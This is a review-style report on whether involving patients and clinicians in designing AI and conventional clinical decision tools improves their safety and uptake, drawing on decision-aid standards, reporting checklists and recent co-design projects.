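# Involving patients in the design of AI clinical decision tools: does it make them safer and more widely used?

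## Decision aids, AI decision support and ways of involving users

A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or website that sets out the options for a health decision, with the benefits and harms of each, and helps a person work out what matters to them. Decision aids support shared decision making, in which patient and clinician choose together, using the evidence and the patient's preferences. Clinical decision support is software that gives advice or information about a particular patient, usually to a clinician. Developers now use models learned from data, including language models, in both kinds of tool.

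Under international standards for patient decision aids, developers should ask future users what they need, have them check the content and try out early versions with them. This is meant to make the tools safer and more widely used. Whether it does is an empirical question, which is harder to settle when neither clinicians nor patients can follow how a tool reached its answer.

### One decision, three tools

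People with advanced knee osteoarthritis can have the joint replaced or continue with exercise, weight loss, painkillers and injections. Many people benefit considerably from surgery, but about 20% see no clinically meaningful improvement, according to *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025). The right choice depends partly on the condition of the knee and partly on how the person weighs their pain against surgery, months of recovery and the chance that the operation won't help much.

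At a minimum, a decision aid describes the condition, states the choice, lists the options with their benefits and harms, and asks readers which of these matter most to them. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) sets out this content and treats the odds of each outcome as optional. A decision aid does not recommend for or against surgery, and *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* (Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues, 2013) makes this part of the definition. Studies differ in what the surgeon sees. In the Canadian pilot trial *Decision aid for patients considering total knee arthroplasty with preference report* (Stacey, Hawker and colleagues, 2014), patients received an aid and surgeons received a separate report of each patient's preferences. In the Danish study *Effect of an in-consult patient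 decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* (Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues, 2026), surgeons used an aid during the consultation.

A rule-based alert follows conditions set in advance. Van de Velde, Kortteisto and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a Tailored Intervention With Computerized Clinical Decision Support*, designed six sets of rules for general practitioners (GPs) in Norway, Belgium and Finland, to run inside the patient's electronic record. If the patient is over 45 and the record holds a code for a knee complaint, the GP sees a suggestion to consider osteoarthritis, along with the diagnostic criteria. If a patient with osteoarthritis is overweight, a reminder suggests dietary counselling, and weight-loss surgery when the body mass index is above 35. If the GP has prescribed anti-inflammatory tablets, another reminder mentions gels or paracetamol. One rule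 prompts the GP to discuss the treatment plan with the patient and links to patient decision aids. Clicking on a reminder opens an explanation of how it works and which guideline it comes from.

Simple rules can also determine who gets to see a surgeon. Many local health purchasers in the UK have refused surgical referral to patients who score above a cut-off on the Oxford Knee Score, a 48-point scale on which lower scores mean a worse knee. Some set the cut-off at 19 or 24, although patients with those scores have at least an 80% chance of a meaningful improvement from surgery (Dakin, Eibich and colleagues, 2020, *Who gets referred for knee or hip replacement?*). These were poor rules, but a patient who scored 25 could read the rule, see why they had been refused, and argue against it.

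Jayakumar and colleagues tested Joint Insights, an AI decision aid from the company OM1, at a clinic in Austin, Texas. Patients go through three modules. One teaches them about osteoarthritis and its treatments and ends with a four-question test. Another asks how much lasting pain relief they want, whether they are ready to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they would accept. The last uses their age, sex, weight, smoking status, other illnesses, X-ray grade, knee and mental health scores and recent hospital use to produce a personal report with their estimated chance of a meaningful improvement after surgery and an estimated complication rate. In an earlier trial of the tool, *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021), patient and surgeon received the report at the same time, and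 the surgeon then went through the numbers with the patient.

The developers fitted the model to data on more than 700,000 people who had had a knee replaced. They combined regression with gradient boosting, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. On separate validation data, the model for benefit had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.77. This means that, given one patient who improved and one who did not, it would assign the higher chance of benefit to the one who improved about 77 times in 100. The model for complications scored 0.72. Everyone in the training data had the operation, so the personal estimates cover only outcomes after surgery. For the alternatives, patients have only the general information in the teaching module.

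Neither the patient nor the surgeon can trace how those inputs became a figure of, say, 68%. A tool is opaque, as the term is used here, when its users cannot follow how it reached its output. The same tool can be opaque to some people and not others, since an engineer at the company may be able to inspect the trees. Opacity also comes in degrees. The surgeon can know which facts went in and how well the model ranks patients overall without knowing how it reached the figure for a particular patient.

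US law draws a similar line. Since 2016, some decision support software has been exempt from regulation as a medical device, provided among other things that it is meant to let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations and not "rely primarily" on them. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, sets out the test. Software that fails the test counts as a "device" and falls under the FDA's rules, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The test depends on what the maker intends, which doesn't guarantee that a busy surgeon will review the basis.

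### The IPDAS development process

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration began in 2003 at a conference in Swansea, Wales. By then hundreds of decision aids were available or in development, and readers had trouble telling which to trust. The collaboration's first checklist had 74 criteria, and its standards called for a systematic, documented development process. To find out how developers worked in practice, Coulter, Stilwell and colleagues (2013) reviewed trial reports of 86 decision aids, related papers on their development, and accounts from organisations that had produced several. They used this evidence to draw up a model process in *A systematic development process for patient decision aids*.

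Development starts with scoping. Developers define the condition, the decision and the audience, and set up a steering group of patients, clinicians and other experts. At this stage, users can help frame the decision itself. For a knee problem, the choice may be less about whether to have surgery than whether to have it now or in five years, and a patient is well placed to point that out.

The next step is needs assessment, which means finding out what people facing the decision know, want to know and lack. Under the model, developers ask both patients and clinicians. Developers at the Dutch Institute for Healthcare Improvement used focus groups and a literature review. A Mayo Clinic team working on Statin Choice, an aid about cholesterol drugs for people with diabetes, instead observed consultations and then early versions of the aid in use. Observation can reveal problems that nobody thinks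 to mention in a focus group, such as how little time the visit leaves for reading.

Developers then summarise the clinical evidence, choose a format, plan how the aid will reach people and build a prototype to revise. Coulter and colleagues found no consensus on how to decide which facts to include, and noted that teams often argue over it. Patients on the team can say which outcomes matter most to them, and their ranking may differ from that in the clinical literature.

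In alpha testing, patients and clinicians who have been involved in developing the prototype check whether it makes sense and is easy to use. The developers revise it, and the cycle repeats. Such a test might catch a problem with the knee tool, whose makers define "risk" as the chance of being no better, or worse, after surgery, and count complications separately. A patient who took "risk" in its everyday sense would misread the number, and developers can discover this by watching people read the page.

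Beta testing moves to real conditions, with patients and clinicians who had no part in the development. People who helped write an aid already know what it means, so their understanding is weak evidence that others will understand it. The focus also shifts from clarity to feasibility, including whether the aid fits into the visit and what patients and clinicians think of using it. Developers then produce a final version for use or further evaluation. A randomised trial at this stage measures the effects of the finished tool, while alpha and beta testing guide changes to it.

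The process can be slow. Three web-based aids from Cardiff University took two to three years each, but the Dutch team made six in twelve months by starting from existing clinical guidelines. Few of the 86 aids appeared to have gone through every step. Developers had field-tested only about half with patients and fewer with outside clinicians, and only 17% of the reports described a method for reviewing the clinical evidence. Many of the reports gave little detail about development, and most of the aids were older than the standards.

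### From consultation to co-design

A developer can follow all of these steps and still give users very little say. Van de Velde and colleagues report that experts first picked 9 of 22 guideline recommendations, decided to promote them with computer reminders, and sketched the rules. Then 22 patients and 8 GPs, in six focus groups, looked at screenshots and discussed what would make the system succeed or fail. This consultation allowed participants to improve the reminders but gave them little opportunity to say that reminders were the wrong idea.

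In user-centred design, designers study users, build something, watch people use it and repeat, but they make the decisions themselves. *Systematic Development of Patient Decision Aids* (Witteman, Maki and colleagues, 2021) reports that decision aid developers have widely adopted user-centred principles, though their processes range from minimal to elaborate. The Cardiff projects fit this description because patients, clinicians and policymakers took part at every step while a management group kept editorial control.

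In co-design, users share in making the decisions. A group based mostly at the University of Sydney, which includes consumer advocates, argues in *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* (2026) that co-design has to start before the project does. Otherwise, users end up in what the group calls "faux-design", commenting on a solution that others have already chosen. The number of workshops is a poor guide to whether a project is co-designed, because even ten rounds of feedback on a fixed plan are still consultation.

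The current standards require less than co-design. IPDAS 5.0, which Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025) summarise in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, makes it essential for an aid to describe how potential users took part in designing, developing or refining a prototype. Reporting on co-design is desirable, as is observing people while they use the aid. A developer can therefore meet the essential criterion by honestly describing a modest consultation.

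The term "users" also covers people who want different things. The focus groups on the knee reminders identified 59 factors that might affect success, of which 8 were raised only by patients, 23 only by GPs and 28 by both. The samples were small and recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so the exact split means little, but a team that had asked only one group would have missed a good part of the list. Clinicians who distrust a decision aid are also unlikely to encourage patients to look at it, as Coulter and colleagues point out, whatever patients thought of it in testing. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of generative AI by whether they serve patients, caregivers, clinicians or the conversation between them. US law also treats these users differently, as the exemption covers advice to health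 professionals, while software for patients that meets the definition of a device stays under the FDA's existing policies.

We therefore need to check who took part in developing each tool. Patients were the main readers of the knee tool. In their 2021 report on it, Jayakumar and colleagues describe testing in the clinic and discussions of the tool's fidelity "between the clinical team and the company".

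### Safety and adoption

Safety covers errors, harm and over-reliance. An error occurs when a tool's output is wrong or a user misreads correct output. Harm is the resulting effect on the patient, who may have an operation that leaves them worse off, have one they would have refused had they understood it, or refuse one that would have helped. Over-reliance means following a tool's wrong advice, and researchers can measure it only where they know which advice was wrong.

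IPDAS has a narrower concern, that a badly made aid will bias patients and lead them into poor decisions. That concern suits a booklet that lays out options without recommending one. A personal forecast can also cause harm because the number may be wrong for the patient, even when it is presented clearly and fairly.

Adoption is the share of visits in which the surgeon or patient used the tool, out of all those in which they could have. Trials rarely report how many such visits there were. In the 2025 Austin trial, a research fellow made sure that each patient received the right modules, which is sound practice for measuring effects but makes it impossible to tell who would have used the tool unprompted. Effective tools do not necessarily become widely used, either. Stacey and Volk note that few decision aids stayed in clinical practice once their trials ended, and Joseph-Williams, Abhyankar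 and colleagues (2021), in *What Works in Implementing Patient Decision Aids in Routine Clinical Settings?*, find that decades of evidence of benefit have not led to broad use. Wider use can also increase harm if a tool is flawed, because its mistakes affect more patients.

Developers often have no data on safety or wider use, so they report satisfaction or usability scores. Satisfaction scores tend to be near the top of the scale whatever people receive. In the 2021 trial, the median rating of the consultation was 10, the maximum, both for patients who had the full AI tool and for those who had only the teaching module, although fewer of the AI group gave a lower rating. In the 2025 trial, satisfaction was similar in the two groups, but decision quality, which measures how informed a choice is and how well it matches what the patient wants, was higher with the AI tool. Patients also give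 their ratings on the day, months before anyone could know whether a forecast was right for them.

Usability testing shows whether people can find, read and operate what is on the screen. It is the right way to catch the misread "risk" figure, but it cannot show whether the figure is correct, and people may believe a wrong figure more readily on a clear, pleasant page than on a confusing one. People in a usability session use the tool because a researcher has asked them to, so their use may not predict adoption in a clinic, where they have everything else in the appointment to deal with.

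Coulter and colleagues called the case for each element of their development process "pragmatic rather than evidence-based", and they found no hard evidence that systematic development leads to greater gains in trials or in ordinary use. They still supported it, arguing that a poor decision aid can do harm and that users deserve some assurance about how an aid was developed.

User involvement has since moved up in the standards. For *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), 202 people from 26 countries voted over two rounds, and a change needed 66% agreement in each group of patients, clinicians, researchers and policymakers. The organisers drew their proposals from reviews of the research, but the vote records what experienced people believe will reduce bias. Testing whether they are right requires comparing errors, harm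 and use between tools developed with users and tools developed without them.

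## What developers report about involving users

Since Coulter and colleagues' 2013 review, other researchers have counted how often teams report each development step, for several hundred decision aids and more recently for AI tools. The counts for AI tools mostly cover the involvement of clinicians.

### Decision aids and other personal health tools

Vaisson, Provencher and colleagues (2021), in *User Involvement in the Design and Development of Patient Decision Aids*, collected 607 articles on 325 decision aid projects and 65 other personal health tools, such as those for education or managing an illness. They sorted what each team reported into three activities: understanding users, building or refining a prototype, and observing people using it. A project counted under an activity if its team reported even one step, so a single focus group counted the same as a year of focus groups.

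| What projects reported | Decision aids (325) | Other personal health tools (65) |
|---|---|---|
| Users took part in understanding needs | 50% | 91% |
| Users took part in building or refining the prototype | 35% | 49% |
| Users took part in observed use of the prototype | 84% | 92% |
| Repeated cycles of design and revision | 74% | 92% |
| Preliminary evaluation, such as usability or feasibility testing | 66% | 89% |

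Most decision aid teams watched people use what they had made, but only half reported involving users in working out what was needed, and about a third in building the prototype. A patient who first sees a knee decision aid as a nearly finished website can point out a confusing sentence, but there may not be enough time or money left for larger changes, as Witteman, Chipenda Dansokho and colleagues (2015) noted in the protocol for this review, *User-centered design and the development of patient decision aids*. One developer interviewed for *Involving members of vulnerable populations in the development of patient decision aids* (2017) said that teams often think they know the answer, put something together and only engage users "after the final steps".

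The comparison probably makes decision aids look worse than they are. Other health tools qualified for the review only if their developers described the method as user-centred or human-centred design, while decision aids qualified whatever method their developers used. The 91% therefore comes from teams that had already said they were committed to studying users, and ordinary health apps may do much worse. Even in this group, about half reported no user involvement in building the prototype. Where teams reported repeated cycles, the median was three for both decision aids and other tools.

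### The UCD-11 scale

The same research group then used its data to build a score, the UCD-11, which it presents in *An 11-Item Measure of User- and Human-Centered Design for Personal Health Tools* (2021). The score is the number of yes answers to eleven yes-or-no questions.

Two questions cover the period before there is a prototype to test: whether users helped the team understand their needs, and whether they helped design or refine the tool. Five cover testing and revision: whether users took part in evaluating the tool, whether anyone asked their opinion of it, whether anyone observed them using it, whether there were at least three cycles of revision, and whether the team reported what it changed between cycles. The last four cover other experts: whether health professionals gave an opinion, whether the team consulted them before the first prototype, whether it consulted them again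 before the final one, and whether an expert panel took part.

The 348 projects with enough information to score had a median score of 6. The median was 5 for decision aids and 7 for the other tools. Scores showed no trend over the years, although the International Patient Decision Aid Standards criteria had been available to developers since 2006.

The score measures how many kinds of activity took place, not how well the team carried them out or how much say users had. A co-design project therefore scores no higher for sharing decisions with patients. The scale's developers started with 19 possible questions and dropped eight that explained too little of the variation between projects. These included whether users belonged to the research team, whether a patient organisation took part, whether the users were facing the health problem at the time, and whether the team had included people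 from vulnerable groups.

A team could even score 6, the median, without meeting a patient. The four questions about experts don't require patient involvement. A cycle of revision requires only that someone outside the team sees the tool, and that person could be a doctor. A randomised trial of the finished tool also earns a point for user involvement in evaluation, although the patients in it may have had no influence on the design. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which is guidance for trial reports, defines involvement more narrowly, as research done with or by patients, and distinguishes it from enrolling them as participants. This distinction affects any count of studies that involve patients. *Engagement of people with lived experience in the design and development* of digital mental health interventions, a 2026 review, excluded 399 articles at the full-text stage because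 nothing clearly indicated that people with lived experience had done more than provide data.

### What authors leave out

Scorers who work from published articles treat anything an article does not mention as not done. To test how much this matters, Witteman and colleagues used the UCD-11 to score 66 articles on the development of decision aids, all of which cited the 2013 IPDAS process. They then asked the authors to score their own projects and received replies for 54 articles. The reviewers' average was 6.45 out of 11, and the authors' average was 9.62.

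Witteman and colleagues concluded that developers consistently underreport user involvement, and this is probably a large part of the explanation. Journal articles are short, and it is easy to leave out an early round of interviews or a conversation with three GPs about a draft. Vaisson's group had checked its extracted data with the original authors and found few errors, so the reviewers had read the articles correctly and the information was missing from them.

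But authors also have reasons to score themselves generously. The questions make the favorable answer obvious, the work may be years old, and nobody checked the replies. The 12 who didn't reply may have had less to report. The true average is probably between 6.45 and 9.62. Vaisson's percentages call for the same caution and are better read as minimums than as estimates.

Scores from different sources are hard to compare. Some developers now rate their own process; *Development of a Web-Based Multimedia Patient Decision Aid for Rheumatoid Arthritis* (2026), for example, reports a self-rating on the UCD-11. A developer could give a process a 9 and a reviewer could give the same process a 6. Witteman and colleagues have published a reporting checklist to reduce such differences.

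### Clinicians in the design of AI decision support

*Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad review of user involvement in AI decision support. It covers 37 studies from 2012 to February 2026 in which clinical staff took part in developing, piloting, implementing or evaluating such a system. Only eight used terms such as co-design, co-creation or participatory design, so the reviewers also accepted consultation. They acknowledge that several of the 37 would not count as participatory on a strict definition.

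Physicians took part in nearly all the studies. Going by the review's citations, nurses took part in at least 16 and therapists in at least 5. Participants were mostly the system's intended users, which is sensible but leaves out people who work alongside it. Rambach and colleagues argue that leaving them out can affect the model as well as the interface. Nurses notice small changes in behaviour and daily functioning that often don't reach the record in a structured form, so a model trained on the record never receives them, and a design team made up of doctors may not notice the omission.

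Most teams involved clinicians at one or two stages, usually design or evaluation, and few kept them involved throughout. Thirty-two of the studies used interviews, focus groups or workshops, and 18 used usability techniques such as asking people to think aloud while doing a task. Ten tested the system in simulations or near-clinical conditions. Time was the usual obstacle. Five studies reported paying participants or giving them protected time, and one team ran separate sessions for doctors and nurses so that hierarchy would not affect what people said.

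Clinicians had an uneven influence on the AI itself. In six studies, they helped to identify the variables, which are the facts about a patient that the model uses, such as age or X-ray grade. In 19 studies, participants commented on the data, for example by pointing out incomplete records, coding problems or missing patient groups. They usually did so in passing, because few teams had sought their help with data quality.

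Developers less often report involving users in work on labels. A label is the answer attached to each training example, which the model learns to reproduce. In one study, therapists annotated the data themselves. For the knee tool, the label is whether a patient improved meaningfully after surgery, and a patient who wants to get back to laying floors may define "meaningfully" differently from a surgeon. If the label is wrong, the forecast will be wrong too, and changing the screen can't correct it.

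Explanations received much more attention. In about 20 studies, clinicians helped shape or test how the system presents its reasoning, such as through charts or highlighted features, mostly by reacting to prototypes. Nine studies described user involvement as useful for finding mismatches between the developers' assumptions and clinical reasoning, and for revising the system's logic or interface in response.

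Developers kept most decisions about the model and algorithm to themselves. Rambach and colleagues see this as a sign of unequal power, which seems too broad. Engineers can reasonably choose between gradient boosting and a neural network, although the choice affects how opaque the tool will be. But what to predict, for which patients, and from which data are clinical questions as much as technical ones, and it is more worrying that users had so little part in those decisions.

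Safety came up indirectly. Ten studies stressed preserving clinicians' autonomy and avoiding over-reliance. Participants in four raised concerns about fairness and bias more directly, including the risks of anchoring on the system's recommendation and of uneven performance across patient groups. Most teams did not explicitly discuss fairness with users. A concern raised in a workshop can lead a team to add a button for rejecting a suggestion, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the button prevents over-reliance.

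### Patients in the same studies

Rambach and colleagues don't say how many of the 37 studies included patients. They mention patients, carers or their representatives in three lists of additional participants, alongside managers, engineers, pharmacists and AI experts. The lists cite 16 different studies in total, so going by these lists, at most 16 included patients. The number is probably lower, because a study that involved an engineer but no patient would also be listed.

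Six of the systems were meant to support shared decision making between doctors and patients. In two of them, the clinicians were all psychiatrists, and one of these teams tested its tool with standardised patients, people trained to play a patient's part. Such tests can help show whether a psychiatrist can use the tool during a conversation, but not whether someone who is ill would want it there.

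The reviewers searched for studies with clinical staff and excluded those without them, so 16 out of 37 is not a rate of patient involvement in AI. An AI decision aid that developers had built with patients alone would not have qualified. The reviewers also excluded studies with no sign of participation, ten of them after reading the full text, so the 37 don't show how often AI developers consult clinicians either. Vaisson and colleagues, in contrast, accepted any article that described at least one development step for a decision aid, whether or not users took part.

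*Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools* (2026) covers 40 collaborative studies on digital tools for cancer care. Only two explicitly used AI or data-driven methods. Most of the others were about apps, telehealth platforms and websites.

### Patient involvement in AI prediction studies

A growing number of reviews score prediction studies against a reporting checklist, and these are a better source for how often developers report involving patients. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should cover when they develop or evaluate a clinical prediction model, whether with regression or machine learning. Under item 19, authors should describe any patient and public involvement or state that there was none. Such involvement was one of the developments that led Collins and colleagues to update the 2015 version, and they sought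 patients for the panel that voted on the items.

Four reviews from 2025 and 2026 used the checklist:

- Smiley, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis*, treatment and prognosis, took the 45 most recent studies, 15 for each purpose. None reported patient involvement.
- *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* (2026) covers 13 studies of models that predict flare-ups of chronic lung disease. The rate was 7.7%, which is one study.
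- *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (2026) covers nine studies in which language models pulled information out of breast cancer pathology reports. Eight did not mention patient involvement.
- *A Scoping Review of the Photographic Assessment of Donor Liver Steatosis* (2026) covers six studies of AI that judges from photographs how fatty a donor liver is. None had any information on patient involvement.

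That makes at most two of the 73 studies. These are convenience samples from a few areas of medicine, and some of the studies predate the guideline. The models also differ in how directly they affect a patient's decision. Patients have an obvious interest in how a tool forecasts their cancer, and a less direct one in how software copies a tumour's size from a report into a database.

Underreporting could explain some of the shortfall. Smiley and colleagues wrote of a "complete absence" of involvement, but they put "no" and "not reported" in a single category, so their finding shows only that no involvement was reported. Still, for underreporting to hide a common practice, AI authors would have to be leaving out nearly all of the involvement, whereas decision aid authors had left out roughly a third of what they later claimed to have done.

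Poor reporting of patient involvement is common across health research, but the AI figures are low even by that standard. *Patient Bridge Role* (2025) cites an analysis of 3,000 health research papers from 2020, of which 79.4% did not report patient involvement. Journals can raise the reporting rate by asking about involvement. *The BMJ* has required a statement on it since 2015 and *BMJ Open* since 2018, according to *Patient and Public Involvement (PPI) in Secondary Data Analysis* (2025). In *The BMJ*'s family of journals, about 40% of these statements report that involvement took place, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. The other 60% are still useful because they let readers know that patients were not involved.

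A good statement also explains the limits of involvement, which a simple yes or no cannot show. *Dynamic prediction of cardiovascular risk from linked primary care records* (2026), a protocol for a risk model in New South Wales, reports that patients had no direct part in designing the modelling methods, but that consumer representatives sat on the steering committee and a separate reference group, which help choose research questions, oversee data use and interpret findings.

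### What reporting guidelines require

TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for writing articles, so authors who consulted no patients can comply with item 19 by saying so in one sentence. Other items cover the model's intended users and the interaction and expertise it requires of them. Of the studies that Smiley and colleagues reviewed, 91% did not report the required interaction and expertise.

A separate checklist, DECIDE-AI, covers small early studies of AI decision support in live clinical use. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it in full. Its items include usability, errors, harm and how often users disagreed with the AI. It treats users and patients as separate groups, with separate instructions for describing how each was recruited. Authors should also state how patients helped develop the research question and design and conduct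 the study. An author could therefore complete all 27 items without saying whether any patient helped design the tool.

Developers don't always follow the DECIDE-AI checklist. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues scored 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. On average, the studies met 84.7% of the generic items, such as stating objectives and conflicts of interest, but only 30.3% of the items specific to AI, which include safety and usability. None of the studies cited the checklist, but many were published before it or soon after.

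Some recent advice covers more than reporting. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (2025) recommends involving clinicians, patients and the public from the outset, and first asking whether a new model is needed, since more than 900 already exist to support decisions about breast cancer. *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design* (2026) links participatory methods to specific items of TRIPOD+AI, as a starting point for other researchers. Developers have more guidance on involving patients in AI models than they did five years ago, but little of it is binding.

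### From practice to effect

The developers in these reviews generally speak well of involving users. Many of the teams that Rambach and colleagues reviewed reported that it helped them identify practical requirements and improve usability, and some thought it had built trust. These are the impressions of people who ran the projects, often with small samples from one site and a prototype system. In four of the studies, several authors had substantial ties to the company developing the product. A team that involved users also can't know how its tool would have turned out without them.

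In its 2015 protocol, Vaisson's group planned to examine which development practices are associated with better outcomes, such as greater knowledge or clearer values. The published review only describes the practices, and the developers of the UCD-11 left its relationship to other variables to later research.

Witteman and colleagues found a problem with trying to answer that question by comparing published scores with trial results. When developers scored their own projects, most decision aid teams that knew the IPDAS process reported doing nearly everything on the list. The standard deviation of their scores was only 1.16 points, compared with 3.10 when reviewers scored the articles. If the developers are even roughly right, much of the difference between a 4 and a 9 reflects how fully a team wrote up its work. Well-funded teams can also afford more focus groups, better designers and longer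 articles, so a tool with a high score might do better for reasons that have little to do with involving users.

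## What patients say and change in interviews and workshops

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 report what patients asked for and whether anyone acted on it, which counts of involvement leave out. Most of the patients in these projects changed a tool's language and appearance, or contributed to advice about future tools. Changes to the models came mainly from one British project, where patients had regular contact with the people building the models.

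### Advice about future tools

Desai, Dobes and colleagues (2026) held six online group discussions with 16 patient and carer advocates for *Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations for the Design and Implementation of Generative AI–Supported*, a study of decision support for patients. Seven advocates took part in early 2024 and nine that November. The groups discussed two example tools. One asks follow-up questions when a patient reports a cough through an online portal, then sends the doctor a summary. The other texts patients to remind them about new medication, asks about symptoms and updates the care team.

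Participants accepted AI tools as long as clinicians oversaw them. They wanted to know when they were dealing with AI, who owned the tool and where their data went, and they wanted to be able to opt out and reach a person. One asked for a spoken version for people with dementia or carers under stress. Participants also expected that a doctor who hadn't read the summary would ask for everything again, which better chatbot questions would not prevent.

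This work changed a list of recommendations but no tool. The researchers drew seven recommendations from the first groups, and the November participants rated, ranked and discussed them. "Consult patients" became advice to co-design and test tools with patients and clinicians, as well as to consult patients before introducing the tools. In the final ranking, this tied for first place with standards for safe and transparent use. Continuous monitoring was among the lowest-ranked items, although participants had said good standards could lead to it.

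Work on chatbots that take medical histories in paediatric intensive care is at an earlier stage: Collins, Fackler and colleagues (2025), in *Critical conversations*, had no participants and built no tool. They propose recruiting families who have been through intensive care but are not there now, keeping a core group throughout the design, and using comic strips to help children contribute ideas. Of four levels of participation (consult, include, collaborate and own), they want families to start at "collaborate". They also suggest that parents approve or edit the chatbot's summary before the medical team sees it.

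In their article, they already favour giving clinicians a summary that lists possible diagnoses, and using a language model rather than fixed rules. Families who joined could still decide a good deal, such as when during a child's stay to use the chatbot, but the project would already have chosen a chatbot as the answer to rushed history taking. Patients have had little say in this field so far. *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems for Automating Medical History* (2025), which also covers triage, included 86 studies, and only one reflected patients' perspectives.

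### Changes to wording and interface

People can be more specific when they have something to look at. For *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people with at least two long-term conditions. Each received a description of "Janet", who needs an antidepressant on top of her other medicines, and a PDF of the screen she and her GP would see, showing the predicted effects of different drugs on her health.

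One participant asked what "eGFR" (a measure of kidney function) and "HbA1c" (a measure of blood sugar) meant, and what counts as a unit of alcohol. Another had trouble reading white text on blue. Many doubted that a ten-minute appointment was long enough to go through the screen, and some suggested longer appointments or sending it out in advance. They also asked where the data came from and whether drug companies had influenced it. Spurway and colleagues turned these comments into recommendations for later tools.

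Some of these requests are relevant to safety. A patient who is unsure what a unit of alcohol is may misreport how much they drink, and the prediction would then be based on a wrong figure.

Bryant, Hallett and colleagues (2026), in *An Evidence-Based AI Virtual Assistant for Young People With Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder*, went further and built a prototype chatbot for people aged 16 to 25. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o language model with National Health Service materials. Nine people who had ADHD or supported someone with it took part in workshops, as did three health professionals. The resulting specification called for plain language, short chunks of information and no emojis, and ruled out words such as "deficit" and "low-functioning" outside clinical definitions. A young person designed the logo. The health professionals asked what the chatbot should tell people who have no GP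 or are in the youth justice system. Six people with lived experience then commented aloud on the prototype, including its avatar, voice and messages.

The listed workshop topics did not include the choice of language model. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (2026) describes a similar division of work in a Chinese project. Patients, carers and health workers shaped features such as short videos and culturally relevant advice, while physicians, public health experts and engineers turned the community's needs into technical solutions.

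### Changes to data, outcomes and cut-offs

AI-Multiply, a project at Newcastle University and Queen Mary University of London, applies AI to health records to study people with several long-term conditions and many medicines. Its Newcastle patient group began with 30 people who had such conditions or cared for someone who did. Thompson, Bartle and colleagues (2025) report in *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research* that when researchers asked the group early on what AI should predict, patients wanted quality of life, periods of wellness and independence. The researchers had been thinking of death and hospital readmission, which were in the records. The outcomes patients wanted were mostly missing from the records, so the researchers could be unable to act on these requests even when they agreed with them.

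The group's organisers then concluded that they should have been talking to junior researchers, who chose the data and interpreted the results from day to day, rather than to the senior staff who set the strategy. *Targeting everyday decision makers in research* (Reynolds, Mountain and colleagues, 2025) describes the online sessions that followed. Between May and November 2024, junior researchers gave 11 presentations of unfinished work to an average of 19 patients and carers.

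Several presenters changed their models or analyses. One added lifestyle factors, particularly smoking and heavy drinking. Another, who was using language models to predict health outcomes, decided to test them against existing risk scores after a patient asked what advantage they had. This comparison is useful because a clinic has little reason to accept an opaque model that can't beat a simple score. A kidney disease researcher revised the analysis after patients discussed the difference between age-related decline and disease. In surveys, eight of the 11 presenters said the sessions would "definitely" influence their work, and three said "possibly".

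Other sessions achieved less. In one about choosing psoriasis drugs, questions about the disease took up most of the hour, and the researcher made no immediate changes to her methods. The organisers later capped attendance at ten.

Patients have also changed the direction of other AI projects. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* (2026) cites a community that helped redevelop a flawed kidney transplant algorithm, and a severe mental illness project that turned towards explainable AI because of its patient contributors. Some teams now plan for this influence. Two members of the public affected by epilepsy are co-authors of *Developing and validating a clinical prediction model to predict epilepsy-related emergency department attendance, hospital admission or death* (2025) and will help choose the model's variables.

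Risk cut-offs have had less attention. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) asked 18 patients about a model that predicts depression after childbirth. The model recommends a mental health referral when the risk is above 30%. Patients had trouble understanding why the cut-off was there, and one asked about "those people in the middle". Health professionals were also unsure, and one asked whom a nurse should call about a patient at 32%. The choice of cut-off depends partly on how patients weigh an unnecessary referral against a missed illness, so patients have as much reason to discuss the cut-off as the wording.

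| Project | Patients and carers | Wording and interface | Workflow | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 16 advocates | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |
| Collins and colleagues | None | Proposals by the researchers | Proposals by the researchers | Proposals by the researchers |
| Spurway and colleagues | 18 patients | Advice on colours, terms and languages | Advice on appointment time | Advice to state data sources |
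| Bryant and colleagues | 9 in workshops, 6 in prototype interviews | Plain language, no emojis, room to customise | Advice for people without a GP, raised by clinicians | None listed |
| Reynolds and colleagues | About 19 per session | None listed | None listed | Lifestyle factors, comparison with existing scores, revised kidney analysis |

### The review of 26 studies

These projects are small, and each could be unusual. Hassan, Slight and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids*, reviewed 26 studies, mostly surveys. Ten covered only patients, eight only clinicians, and eight both.

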